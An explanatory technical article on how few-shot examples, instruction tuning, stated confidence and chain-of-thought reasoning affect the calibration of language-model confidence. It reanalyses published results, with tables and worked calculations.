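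Every model answered every question under four prompts. In one, the model had to state its confidence, and in another it had to reason step by step. The other two are the zero-shot and few-shot prompts compared here, which differ in their instructions as well as their examples. The zero-shot prompt includes an instruction to give a best guess, "as short as possible; not a complete sentence". The few-shot prompt has no instruction. It consists of six questions and their reference answers, formatted as earlier turns of a conversation, followed by the new question.

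As the model's own confidence, Xia and colleagues took the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens.

Prometheus, an open language model built for evaluating text, graded the answers to all the prompts. It compared each answer with the reference and gave a 1 if the two meant the same and a 0 otherwise. It was not one of the models under test.

### Calibration error falls, but so does AUROC

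The table gives the results for the five large models on Natural Questions, with the zero-shot figure first and the few-shot figure second.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27b | 0.447 → 0.235 | 0.713 → 0.584 | 0.419 → 0.308 |
| Llama3-70b | 0.458 → 0.336 | 0.747 → 0.532 | 0.426 → 0.364 |
| Llama3.1-70b | 0.308 → 0.172 | 0.722 → 0.640 | 0.326 → 0.266 |
| Qwen2-72b | 0.483 → 0.220 | 0.734 → 0.645 | 0.450 → 0.280 |
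| Mixtral-8x7b | 0.412 → 0.369 | 0.637 → 0.574 | 0.401 → 0.380 |

ECE fell in all five models, by more than half in Qwen2-72b. AUROC also fell in all five. Given one right and one wrong answer from Llama3-70b, the right one had the higher confidence about 75% of the time with the zero-shot prompt but only 53% with the few-shot prompt, close to the 50% expected by chance. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error in an AUROC is roughly 0.02, so most of the drops in AUROC are too large to be noise.

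The Brier scores improved but were still poor. A system that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, and all five models did worse than that both with and without examples, so their probabilities were not usable as they stood.

The other datasets show the same pattern. These are averages over the five large models:

| Dataset | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, few-shot | AUROC, zero-shot | AUROC, few-shot |
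|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| SciQ | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| WikiQA | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

ECE and the Brier score fell in all 20 combinations of large model and dataset, and AUROC fell in 19. The exception was Llama3.1-70b on TriviaQA, where AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.716 while ECE dropped from 0.212 to 0.065.

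The small models were less consistent. Across 21 combinations of model and dataset (TriviaQA, SciQ and WikiQA), ECE fell in 15, but AUROC also fell in 19 and the Brier score improved in only 12. Llama2-7b's ECE rose on every dataset, for example from 0.238 to 0.398 on SciQ. For Gemma2-2b on TriviaQA, examples barely changed ECE (0.195 to 0.209), but AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.620 and the Brier score worsened from 0.211 to 0.303.

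### Checking the paper's measures

The paper's ECE figures are probably ordinary ECEs, although the paper describes them as averages of *squared* gaps between confidence and accuracy, which would be hard to compare with the figures in other studies. They can't be averages of squared gaps, because an ECE calculated that way could not exceed the Brier score, and for Gemma2-27b with the zero-shot prompt, ECE is 0.447 and the Brier score is 0.419. The limit holds because squaring the average error in a bin never gives more than the average squared error in that bin.

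The definition of "AUC" also changed between versions. The published paper defines it as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). A preprint that Xia and colleagues posted in January 2025 describes it as the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, yet has the same figures for Natural Questions.

The size of the figures favours AUROC. If a model has accuracy $a$ and ranks every right answer above every wrong one, selective accuracy is 1 up to coverage $a$ and $a/c$ beyond it, so the area under the accuracy–coverage curve is at most

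$$a+\int_a^1\frac{a}{c}\,dc = a - a\ln a$$

When the prompt asked it to state its confidence, Llama3.1-70b answered less than 40% of Natural Questions correctly. At that accuracy, its area would be about 0.4 if answers were ranked randomly and at most 0.77 if they were ranked perfectly. The reported 0.704 would mean that its token probabilities ranked answers almost perfectly, which is hard to believe of a model with an ECE of 0.301.

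### How far higher accuracy explains the result

Xia and colleagues found that few-shot prompts raised accuracy more than the other prompts did, though they plot the accuracies without listing the numbers. If confidence doesn't change, higher accuracy lowers an overconfident model's ECE. They also found that, across all their combinations of model, dataset and prompt, ECE computed from the models' own probabilities tended to be lower where accuracy was higher, as one would expect if confidence stays high however hard the questions are.

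Mixtral-8x7b's ECE fell by 0.043, which a rise in accuracy alone could easily explain. If the model was overconfident throughout and its confidence did not change, a gain of 4 points in accuracy would be enough. For Qwen2-72b, accuracy would have to rise by 26 points, so its confidence probably fell as well.

The paper also reports a fall in ECE measured after temperature scaling, from 0.280 to 0.092 for Qwen2-72b. Higher accuracy could still explain this fall, because temperature scaling can pull a confidence towards 0.5 but never across it. If a model gives every answer a confidence above 0.5 and gets 35% right, no temperature can bring its ECE below 0.15. If examples then raise accuracy to 45%, or push many of the confidences below 0.5, ECE after scaling can fall a long way even if the model is no better at recognising its errors.

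Higher accuracy might also explain part of the fall in AUROC, if the examples mainly fixed errors that already had low confidence. The results for separately trained confidence models, described below, suggest that this is not the whole explanation.

### How answer length can produce both effects

Few-shot examples often shorten answers, but here they seem to have lengthened them, because only the zero-shot prompt demanded the shortest possible answer. Xia and colleagues mention in an appendix that few-shot prompts usually led to longer answers, but they give no lengths.

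Longer answers could produce the whole pattern. In this invented example, a model gives 100 answers and gets 40 right under both prompts. With the zero-shot prompt, it answers in a word or two:

| Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 10 |

ECE is 0.47 and AUROC is 0.63. The few-shot prompt then leads the model to write half of the answers in each row as full sentences. The extra words have a combined probability of 0.5, so these answers' confidences halve, to 0.475 and 0.375. Nothing else changes. ECE drops to 0.27 because the model was overconfident and half of its confidences are now lower. AUROC drops to 0.56 because a right answer written as a sentence now ranks below a wrong answer written as a single word.

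The results on WikiQA fit this explanation. Its reference answers are sentences from Wikipedia, so examples from it probably lead a model to write sentences. AUROC also fell furthest on this dataset, to an average of 0.53. Longer answers may have raised measured accuracy on WikiQA, since the judge may not accept a one-word answer as equivalent to a full sentence.

Llama2-7b fits less well because its ECE rose. If this older chat model did not follow the request for a short guess, the examples may have shortened its answers, but Xia and colleagues do not report whether its answers got shorter.

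### Separately trained confidence models

The paper's abstract calls few-shot prompts "the most effective", but this claim is about a different source of confidence. Xia and colleagues trained small auxiliary models (BERT, 110 million parameters) to read a question and an answer and predict whether the answer is right. In one version, Calib-1, the auxiliary model learns from a single language model's answers. In another, Calib-n, it reads several language models' answers to the same question, so disagreement among them can signal doubt. For most datasets, the researchers trained the auxiliary models on 2,000 questions with answers already marked right or wrong.

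On Natural Questions, few-shot examples had the opposite effect on these trained models. The table gives results for Calib-n with a standard loss function, again from zero-shot to few-shot.

| Language model | ECE of Calib-n | AUROC of Calib-n | AUROC of the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27b | 0.056 → 0.088 | 0.651 → 0.713 | 0.713 → 0.584 |
| Llama3-70b | 0.040 → 0.061 | 0.670 → 0.730 | 0.747 → 0.532 |
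| Llama3.1-70b | 0.058 → 0.081 | 0.637 → 0.719 | 0.722 → 0.640 |
| Qwen2-72b | 0.046 → 0.076 | 0.664 → 0.712 | 0.734 → 0.645 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 0.032 → 0.085 | 0.634 → 0.686 | 0.637 → 0.574 |

With few-shot answers, the trained models, which are much smaller and use only the text, were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, though their calibration error was slightly higher. The language models' own probabilities became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The errors that remained under the few-shot prompt were therefore not harder to spot in general, which makes it more likely that something like answer length had distorted those probabilities.

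Xia and colleagues support their conclusion about prompts by counting how often each prompt gave the best result. Few-shot prompts did so 546 times, compared with 227 for the prompt asking for stated confidence, 223 for zero-shot and 176 for chain-of-thought, a total of 1,172. Twelve models, four datasets, four measures and six trained variants would give 1,152 comparisons, and ties could account for the other 20. The count therefore probably covers only trained confidence models, so it is not evidence that few-shot examples improve the confidence a user reads from the language model itself.

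Trained calibration models also need labelled questions similar to the ones they will be used on. For Llama3.1-70b with few-shot prompts, the ECE on WikiQA was 0.073 for a Calib-1 model trained on WikiQA and 0.250 for one trained on the other three datasets.

### What instruction tuning does to token probabilities

Xia and colleagues compared 12 instruction-tuned language models but did not test their base versions, so their results can't show whether examples would affect base models in the same way. Other research suggests that tuning itself changes what token probabilities mean.

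The best-known evidence is OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023), which compared GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after this training. The base version was well calibrated and the tuned version was much worse, according to the summary in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026).

A small calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose that, given everything a model knows, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to A. Training to predict text penalises the model by the negative log of the probability it gave to what actually came next, so its average loss is

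$$-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p=0.7$, which is the calibrated value. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average reward is

$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$$

This is highest at $p=1$, where the model always chooses A, so its probability no longer reflects the 30% chance that A is wrong. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its base version, which limits the effect.

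Instruction tuning also worsens the calibration of consistency confidence. Müller and colleagues describe a study by Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, that sampled several short answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. For base models, the share of samples in a group matched how often that answer was right, as long as the model answered directly or in one sentence. This match no longer held after instruction tuning, which Nakkiran and colleagues attribute to the different objectives of pretraining and instruction tuning.

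The content of the training data may matter too. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on information it has already learned makes it overconfident, while fine-tuning on new information improves calibration. A training method that treats the two differently cut Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with standard fine-tuning. The models were fine-tuned for particular tasks, so these results are only indirect evidence about general instruction tuning.

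### A benchmark of up to 20 models

Müller and colleagues tested the effect of tuning directly by comparing base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They used up to 20 open models, which included Llama 3 and 4, Qwen3, Gemma 3, several Mistral models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the first experiment, they used 25,316 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and science, and measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter.

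Instruction tuning worsened ECE in many models, by varying amounts. It more consistently produced what Müller and colleagues call polarisation, where a model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. They observed this in most of the tuned families, with some exceptions among the Mistral models. The gpt-oss and Magistral reasoning models were also polarised, while the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models were less polarised and better calibrated.

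On an easy test, a polarised model can have a low ECE even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Müller and colleagues report two results where the one with the lower ECE had no meaningful relationship between confidence and correctness. Few-shot examples can't raise a polarised model's confidence much further, so its ECE will mostly depend on its accuracy.

All the prompts in this experiment contained three solved examples, so it can't show what adding examples does. It does show that base and tuned models take the format of an answer from different parts of the prompt. Müller and colleagues tried four layouts and measured how much probability the models gave to the letters A to D in total:

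| Prompt layout, each with three examples | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and formatted headings | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Examples in plain text, no instruction | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Instruction and a sentence asking for the label | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Instruction and special answer tags | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Base models picked up the format best from examples alone. Instruction-tuned models followed the format almost perfectly when the prompt included an instruction, except with the special tags, and poorly when it didn't. A tuned model may therefore follow the format less reliably with a few-shot prompt that has no instruction, such as the one Xia and colleagues used, than with a zero-shot prompt that states the format.

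The layout also affects the comparison between base and tuned models. Müller and colleagues used the first layout for their final results because it had the highest average, although it suited tuned models far better than base ones. They then forced the models to choose one of the four letters, which removes the probability given to other text. They had to exclude the base version of Gemma 3 because none of the letters appeared among its 20 most probable tokens.

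### Long answers and repeated samples

In a second experiment, 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models produced 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions. Müller and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt and compared four sources of confidence. Consistency confidence was the best calibrated. Stated confidence and P(True) were poorly calibrated in most models, and P(True) was often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong.

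The fourth source, claim-conditioned probability, checks at each token whether the likely alternatives would change the meaning, then multiplies the resulting scores. In long answers, the product shrank almost to zero and was no longer a useful indicator of correctness. The product of token probabilities that Xia and colleagues used has the same weakness.

Consistency confidence avoids this problem because it compares final answers, so extra words around an answer do not change it. This makes it a sensible second measure for comparing zero-shot and few-shot prompts on open-ended questions, though it is harder to apply when there is no short final answer. Müller and colleagues did not vary the number of examples here either, so their results do not show whether examples make agreement among samples a better or worse guide to correctness.

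### Results by model family

The table shows how often few-shot examples lowered ECE and AUROC for the models' own token probabilities on TriviaQA, SciQ and WikiQA. Lower is better for ECE but worse for AUROC. Each model has three comparisons.

| Family | Models with both prompts | ECE fell | AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7b | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3 | 8b, 70b | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
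| Llama 3.1 | 8b, 70b | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2b, 9b, 27b | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Phi 3 and 3.5 | 4b, 7b | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2 | 72b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mixtral | 8x7b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.3 and 4, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3, gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | None: Müller and colleagues used three examples throughout | No comparison | No comparison |
| Closed models (Claude, Gemini, current GPT models) | None in either study | No comparison | No comparison |

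Examples often improved both measures in the Llama 3.1 family and consistently worsened both in Llama 2. No other family showed either pattern. These two families come from the same developer, so a brand name is not enough to predict the effect. The models tested with both prompts date from 2023 and 2024, so anyone using a newer model would need to run the comparison on it.

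## Confidence that the model states in its answer

A stated confidence does not shrink as the answer gets longer, so it avoids one problem with token probabilities. But the model writes this number as text, so solved examples can influence it just as they influence the answer.

### How examples carry confidence values

The two sets of examples below have the same questions and answers, and differ only in their confidence values. This is Set A:

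```
Question: What is the capital of Japan?
Answer: Tokyo
Confidence: 95%

Question: In what year did the Suez Canal open?
Answer: 1869
Confidence: 90%

Question: Which element has atomic number 72?
Answer: Hafnium
Confidence: 95%
```

This is Set B:

```
Question: What is the capital of Japan?
Answer: Tokyo
Confidence: 95%

Question: In what year did the Suez Canal open?
Answer: 1869
Confidence: 70%

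Question: Which element has atomic number 72?
Answer: Hafnium
Confidence: 40%
```

Both sets show the model that a percentage should follow the answer. Set A also suggests that the percentage is always high, while Set B suggests that it falls as questions get harder. A model might use Set B as intended and give low numbers when it is unsure, or it might pick one of the three numbers in the examples.

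Copying can look like good calibration. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, and for each answer it picks one of the three example values at random:

| Values in the examples | Signed gap | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 95% (Set A) | +0.23 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 95%, 70%, 40% (Set B) | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In all three cases, the model's confidence is useless for finding errors. Yet switching from Set A to Set B almost removes the signed gap, and writing 70% in every example would produce a perfect ECE. So when examples contain confidence values, a lower ECE is weak evidence of better self-assessment unless AUROC also rises.

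### Experiments that vary the values

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of changing the confidence values in the examples. (This is a different group from the one that ran the LLaMA experiments with zero to eight examples.) They studied 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They gave each base model two solved examples with a confidence from 0 to 10.

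When both examples in the prompt had the same confidence value, the models' stated confidence tended to fall within a narrow range. Very high values made it higher and less varied. Values that were close but not identical worked better, and the researchers settled on 5 and 6 for one prompt and 4 and 5 for another. The choice of values also affected task performance, so changing only the confidence numbers in a prompt can change the answers.

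Zhang and colleagues judged the values by how closely stated confidence followed token-probability confidence, so their search does not show which values give the best calibration. Even with the chosen values, the correlation between the two kinds of confidence was weak, averaging 0.135 across all their settings.

The smaller base models mostly stated confidence values around 8 or 10, although their examples contained only 4, 5 or 6. Examples can shift or narrow the range of stated confidence, but tendencies learned in training also affect it.

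In a regression across models, tasks and prompts, stated confidence that varied more correlated more strongly with token probabilities but was numerically further from them. Varied examples may therefore help a user rank answers without making the percentages more accurate.

The prompts may also explain some of the difference in ECE that the study found between model types. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.191 in base models and 0.287 in instruction-tuned ones. The base models were given two examples with middling values, while the instruction-tuned models got the format from a system prompt, one version of which included a single example value of 2.

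Text unrelated to confidence can also change the confidence a model states. Zhang and colleagues put praise, criticism or irrelevant sentences before the question. All three raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token probabilities. If stated confidence rises after someone adds examples, the cause may be the extra text rather than anything the model learned from the examples.

Fine-tuning can produce an extreme form of copying. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), nearly all the confidence values used to train a small Gemma model were high. The model could best match these values by saying 95% every time, because they gave it no information about when to state lower confidence. A prompt like Set A also lacks this information.

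### From fine-tuned GPT-3 to simply asking

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) showed that GPT-3 could state well-calibrated confidence about mathematics questions. It tested both fine-tuning and few-shot prompts. According to *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), 50 examples in the prompt worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on datasets many times larger. Examples can therefore teach a model to state confidence, but most later tests used far fewer than 50.

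*Navigating the Grey Area* adapted this method to express confidence in phrases. For each example question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and added "I'm sure" if it was above 50%. They chose 48 examples with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the prompt included both easy and hard questions for the model.

Tian and colleagues asked models tuned on human feedback to state their confidence as a number. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's stated confidence had about half the calibration error of confidence estimated by repeated sampling.

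Language models tend to give high, round numbers when asked directly for their confidence. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested four models on five datasets, and all four stated confidence in multiples of 5, mostly between 80% and 100%. Telling the model that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" made little difference. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models may be imitating the way people express confidence.

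Some evidence for this comes from training data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traced the stated confidence of three OLMo models to the training texts that influenced it most. For two of the models, more than half of these texts were about confidence rather than the subject of the question. However, for one of those two, a different summary of the same data gave more weight to texts on the subject, so the evidence is mixed.

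### Three examples on TriviaQA and GSM8K

*On Calibration of Large Language Models*, from February 2026, compared stated confidence with and without three solved examples. The examples came from the training set of the same dataset as the test questions. The scores below are Brier scores.

| Dataset | Model | Constant confidence | Zero-shot | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Olmo-3-7B | 0.191 | 0.2717 | 0.2802 |
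| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.192 | 0.2459 | 0.2724 |
| TriviaQA | gpt-oss-20b | 0.158 | 0.1204 | 0.1217 |
| GSM8K | Olmo-3-7B | 0.041 | 0.0444 | 0.0423 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 0.041 | 0.0455 | 0.0429 |
| GSM8K | gpt-oss-20b | 0.027 | 0.0247 | 0.0237 |

The "constant confidence" column is calculated from the paper's other figures and does not appear in the paper. It gives the score a model would get by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

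The paper calculates these Brier scores by comparing stated confidence with the model's *expected accuracy* on a question, which it estimates by sampling 100 answers. If 70 of them are right, the target is 0.7, and a stated confidence of 70% has no error. An ordinary Brier score would compare the 70% with 1 if a single answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the average squared error would be 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The zero-shot scores in the few-shot comparison match those in the paper's main results, which use expected accuracy, so the comparison uses it too.

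The paper proves that the two kinds of score differ only by the natural variation in the model's answers. If $s_i$ is the stated confidence for question $i$ and $\mu_i$ is the expected accuracy, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\mu_i)^2=\text{expected ordinary Brier score}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

The last term does not contain $s_i$, so as long as the answers stay the same, a change in stated confidence changes both scores by the same amount. Qwen3-8B's rise of 0.0265 on TriviaQA is therefore also the expected rise in its ordinary Brier score.

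The examples made little difference apart from that rise. With examples, Olmo-3-7B's score on TriviaQA was worse than the 0.2745 expected from random numbers between 0 and 1. Only gpt-oss-20b scored better than the constant on either dataset, and it did so both with and without examples.

Scores improved on GSM8K and worsened on TriviaQA, possibly because the examples raised stated confidence on both datasets. Higher confidence would usually help on GSM8K, where the models answered about 93% to 96% of the questions correctly, and hurt on TriviaQA, where they answered only 49% to 65% correctly. Comparing mean stated confidence under the two prompts would test this explanation.

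The wording of the request also limits how far the result applies. The model had to estimate its chance of answering correctly before it gave an answer. The request listed ten ranges of probability, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", so even the zero-shot prompt included the full scale. Examples might have a larger effect when the prompt gives no scale, or when the model is assessing a particular answer.

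### Words that match the model's uncertainty

A model can also express confidence through its wording, as in "It's probably Canberra". *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such wording matches the model's internal uncertainty. The study used 19 models and 10 datasets, but compared few-shot prompts on only five models and three datasets of factual questions.

To measure this match, a second model rates how decisively the reply states each claim, from 0 to 1. The researchers then sample 20 more replies and calculate the share that do not contradict the claim, which is a form of consistency confidence. For a reply with $N$ claims, the faithfulness score is

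$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{decisiveness}_n-\text{confidence}_n\bigr|$$

Faithfulness compares how decisively a model words its answer with how many of its samples agree, without checking whether the answer is right. If "probably Canberra" has a decisiveness of 0.7 and 14 of the 20 samples agree with it, the faithfulness score is 1. A model that firmly answers "Sydney" and repeats it in all 20 samples also scores 1, even though the answer is wrong. In most cases, Liu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's faithfulness and its ECE or Brier score.

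A dataset's overall score is an average in which every level of internal confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds certain scores 0 when its internal confidence is 0 and 1 when it is 1, so its average is 0.5. Without instructions to express uncertainty, most models scored about 0.5 or lower. GPT-5 scored 0.46 without such instructions and 0.64 with whichever of four simple instructions worked best on each dataset.

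The next table shows the effect of adding solved examples to one of these instructions.

| Model | Instruction only | Instruction and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Examples helped four of the five models by 0.04 to 0.06 and made Llama 3.1 8B worse. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Liu and colleagues tried five to ten wordings of each type of prompt and reported the one with the best average. A longer instruction that told models to reflect on their own certainty and suggested some hedging phrases worked better, raising average faithfulness by up to 0.24 over the simple instruction.

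Asking models to express uncertainty can also make them decline to answer. They declined about 1% of questions with no instruction, about 7% with the simple instruction, and about 2% with the longer one. The increase under the simple instruction lowered accuracy. Examples full of hedged answers could have a similar effect, so it is worth counting refusals under each prompt.

### Feedback on past confidence

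Examples usually show a model what a good answer looks like. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, instead used the prompt to show a model its own record. The model first answers 50 four-option questions from TruthfulQA and states its confidence in each answer. It then gets a score that depends on its confidence $c$ and whether it was right:

$$\text{right: } 30\log_2(4c)\qquad\text{wrong: } 30\log_2\!\left(\frac{4(1-c)}{3}\right)$$

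Raising the stated confidence from 90% to 99% increases the reward for a right answer from 55 points to 60 and the penalty for a wrong one from 87 to 187. Honest reporting gives the highest average score. A model that is right 70% of the time earns about 19 points per question if it states 70% and about 5 if it states 95%.

The researchers put the full record of the game before each new question. For every round, the record lists the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer and the score, followed by the running accuracy and average confidence. It also includes a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." The full method adds the instruction "Let's think step by step", so the researchers tested the record and the instruction separately. The results are averages over four models and three datasets: TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

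| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Feedback only | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step instruction only | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

The full method cuts ECE by 58%, but most of that reduction comes from the step-by-step instruction, which also raises accuracy by 14 points. Feedback lowers ECE by 0.032 on its own and by 0.036 when added to the instruction. Accuracy does not rise in either case, so these smaller reductions must come from changes in confidence.

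The gains depend on how overconfident the model was initially. Feedback alone lowered the average ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.534 to 0.474 and that of Gemma 3 27B from 0.452 to 0.412. The ECE of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 0.101 to 0.080, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.720 to 0.684. gpt-oss-20b was already well calibrated on GSM8K, and feedback raised its ECE there from 0.011 to 0.049. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to catch common misconceptions, so a poor record on them may make a model too cautious about school mathematics.

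A longer record did not always improve calibration. With the step-by-step instruction, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on GSM8K rose from 0.077 after 10 rounds to 0.106 after 50, while Gemma 3 27B's fell from 0.055 to 0.014. The 50-round record also adds roughly 1,500 to 3,000 tokens to every prompt and requires 50 questions with known answers, though these need not come from the task itself.

The scoring formula itself seems to matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that adds $c-\tfrac14$ for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. They say that this rule also rewards honesty, but it does not. If the model is right with probability $q$, its expected score is

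$$q\left(c-\tfrac14\right)-(1-q)\left(c-\tfrac14\right)=(2q-1)\left(c-\tfrac14\right)$$

Whenever $q$ is above 0.5, this rises with $c$, so the best strategy is to claim the highest confidence allowed. Yet the two rules gave average ECEs only about 0.01 apart. The models were probably responding more to the running averages and the verdict on their overconfidence than to the points. A short summary of accuracy and mean confidence might therefore work nearly as well as the full record, but that would need a separate test.

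### Choosing confidence values for examples

Instruction-tuned models usually don't need examples to learn the format for stating confidence. An instruction that specifies the scale and the position of the number is enough, and it avoids suggesting a narrow range of values. Base models are more likely to need examples, and Zhang and colleagues used them to teach the format. For any model, adding confidence values to the examples makes sense only if it improves AUROC or the Brier score on labelled questions outside the test set.

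The confidence values in the examples should come from the model's own performance. One way is to ask the model each example question ten times and use the share of right answers as the confidence. If the right answer is hafnium and the model gives it in four of ten replies, the value is 40%. The examples should span the range of confidence values, in mixed order. Two or three examples cannot cover much of that range, which may be one reason why small sets have improved calibration so little.

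The answers in the examples matter too. If every answer is correct, an example with 40% confidence pairs low confidence with a correct answer, and a prompt full of such examples could make the model underconfident. Including some of the model's wrong answers fixes this, but may also encourage wrong answers. Asking for confidence in a separate call avoids this side effect, because the model has already answered before the examples appear.

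A numerical scale may be more useful than a few phrases for stating confidence. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times, then took a vote among the answers, weighting each by its stated confidence. Accuracy was 73.1% with unweighted votes, 75.3% with three verbal levels and 78.3% with scores from 0 to 10. This was a small test on one model, and it shows only that the numerical scores helped to choose between answers.

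An experimenter can check for copying by asking the model twice for its confidence in the same saved answers, once with the examples in Set A and once with those in Set B. The average confidence values in the two sets differ by 25 points. If the model's mean confidence shifts by 20 points, it is mostly following the examples, whereas a shift of 2 points means the examples have little effect on its mean.

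A second check is to shuffle the values within Set B, so that Tokyo might get 40% and hafnium 95%. The range and average stay the same, but the values no longer reflect difficulty. If AUROC is just as high after shuffling, the model was not using the link between difficulty and confidence that the examples were meant to teach.

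## Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models

Writing out reasoning usually makes a model more accurate, but it also changes what token-probability confidence measures. The probability of a direct answer depends only on the question, whereas the probability of an answer given after reasoning also depends on that reasoning, which has often already determined the answer.

### How reasoning inflates the answer's probability

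In the apple question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. If the model writes "23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is", it will then give "9" a probability close to 1, because the text has already reached that number. If it leaves out the apples used for lunch and writes "23 + 6 = 29. The answer is", it will give "29" a probability close to 1 for the same reason.

The process has four steps:

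1. The model begins with some uncertainty about how to solve the problem.
2. It starts on one approach, and every later token depends on that choice.
3. The reasoning reaches a result and usually states it.
4. The model repeats the result as its answer, with a probability close to 1.

The uncertainty lies mostly in the second step, so a measure that looks only at the answer in the fourth step misses it. If $x$ is the question, $r$ a chain of reasoning and $a$ an answer, then

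$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{r}p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r)$$

Token-probability confidence after reasoning is $p(a\mid x,r)$ for the one chain that the model wrote. Suppose that 70% of its chains lead to 9, 20% to 27 and 10% to 29, and that the model always gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer the chain reaches. If it behaved this way on a whole set of questions and was right 70% of the time, its signed gap would be +0.29.

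Consistency confidence instead estimates the left-hand side of the equation. Each new reply starts with a new chain, so the share of replies that give "9" will be about 0.7. This works only if the chains are independent. Agreement is also informative only to the extent that wrong answers vary more than right ones. If the model makes the same mistake every time, such as forgetting lunch in all ten chains, the replies will agree perfectly on the wrong answer, 29.

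Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole response, which includes the uncertain step but dilutes it. If a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, the geometric mean is also 0.98. If one of those tokens is instead an even choice between two approaches, with a probability of 0.5, the mean drops only to 0.973.

### Masking the answer in the reasoning

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested this explanation on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers in four instruction-tuned models: Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Qwen3-VL 32B.

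Longer chains of thought went with lower confidence, probably because harder questions need more reasoning. Confidence was higher when the chain mentioned the final answer more often, even among wrong answers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probability of the final answer also rose during the chain at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

In the most direct test, Welch and colleagues took chains of thought that Qwen3-VL-8B had already written, masked every exact mention of the final answer, and recalculated the answer's probability. Accuracy could not change, because the answers stayed the same. As a control, they masked the same number of random tokens. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio, a measure of discrimination that is 0 for a random ranking of the answers and 1 for a perfect one. OK-VQA contains questions that need outside knowledge, and MathVista contains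 mathematical questions about images.

| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

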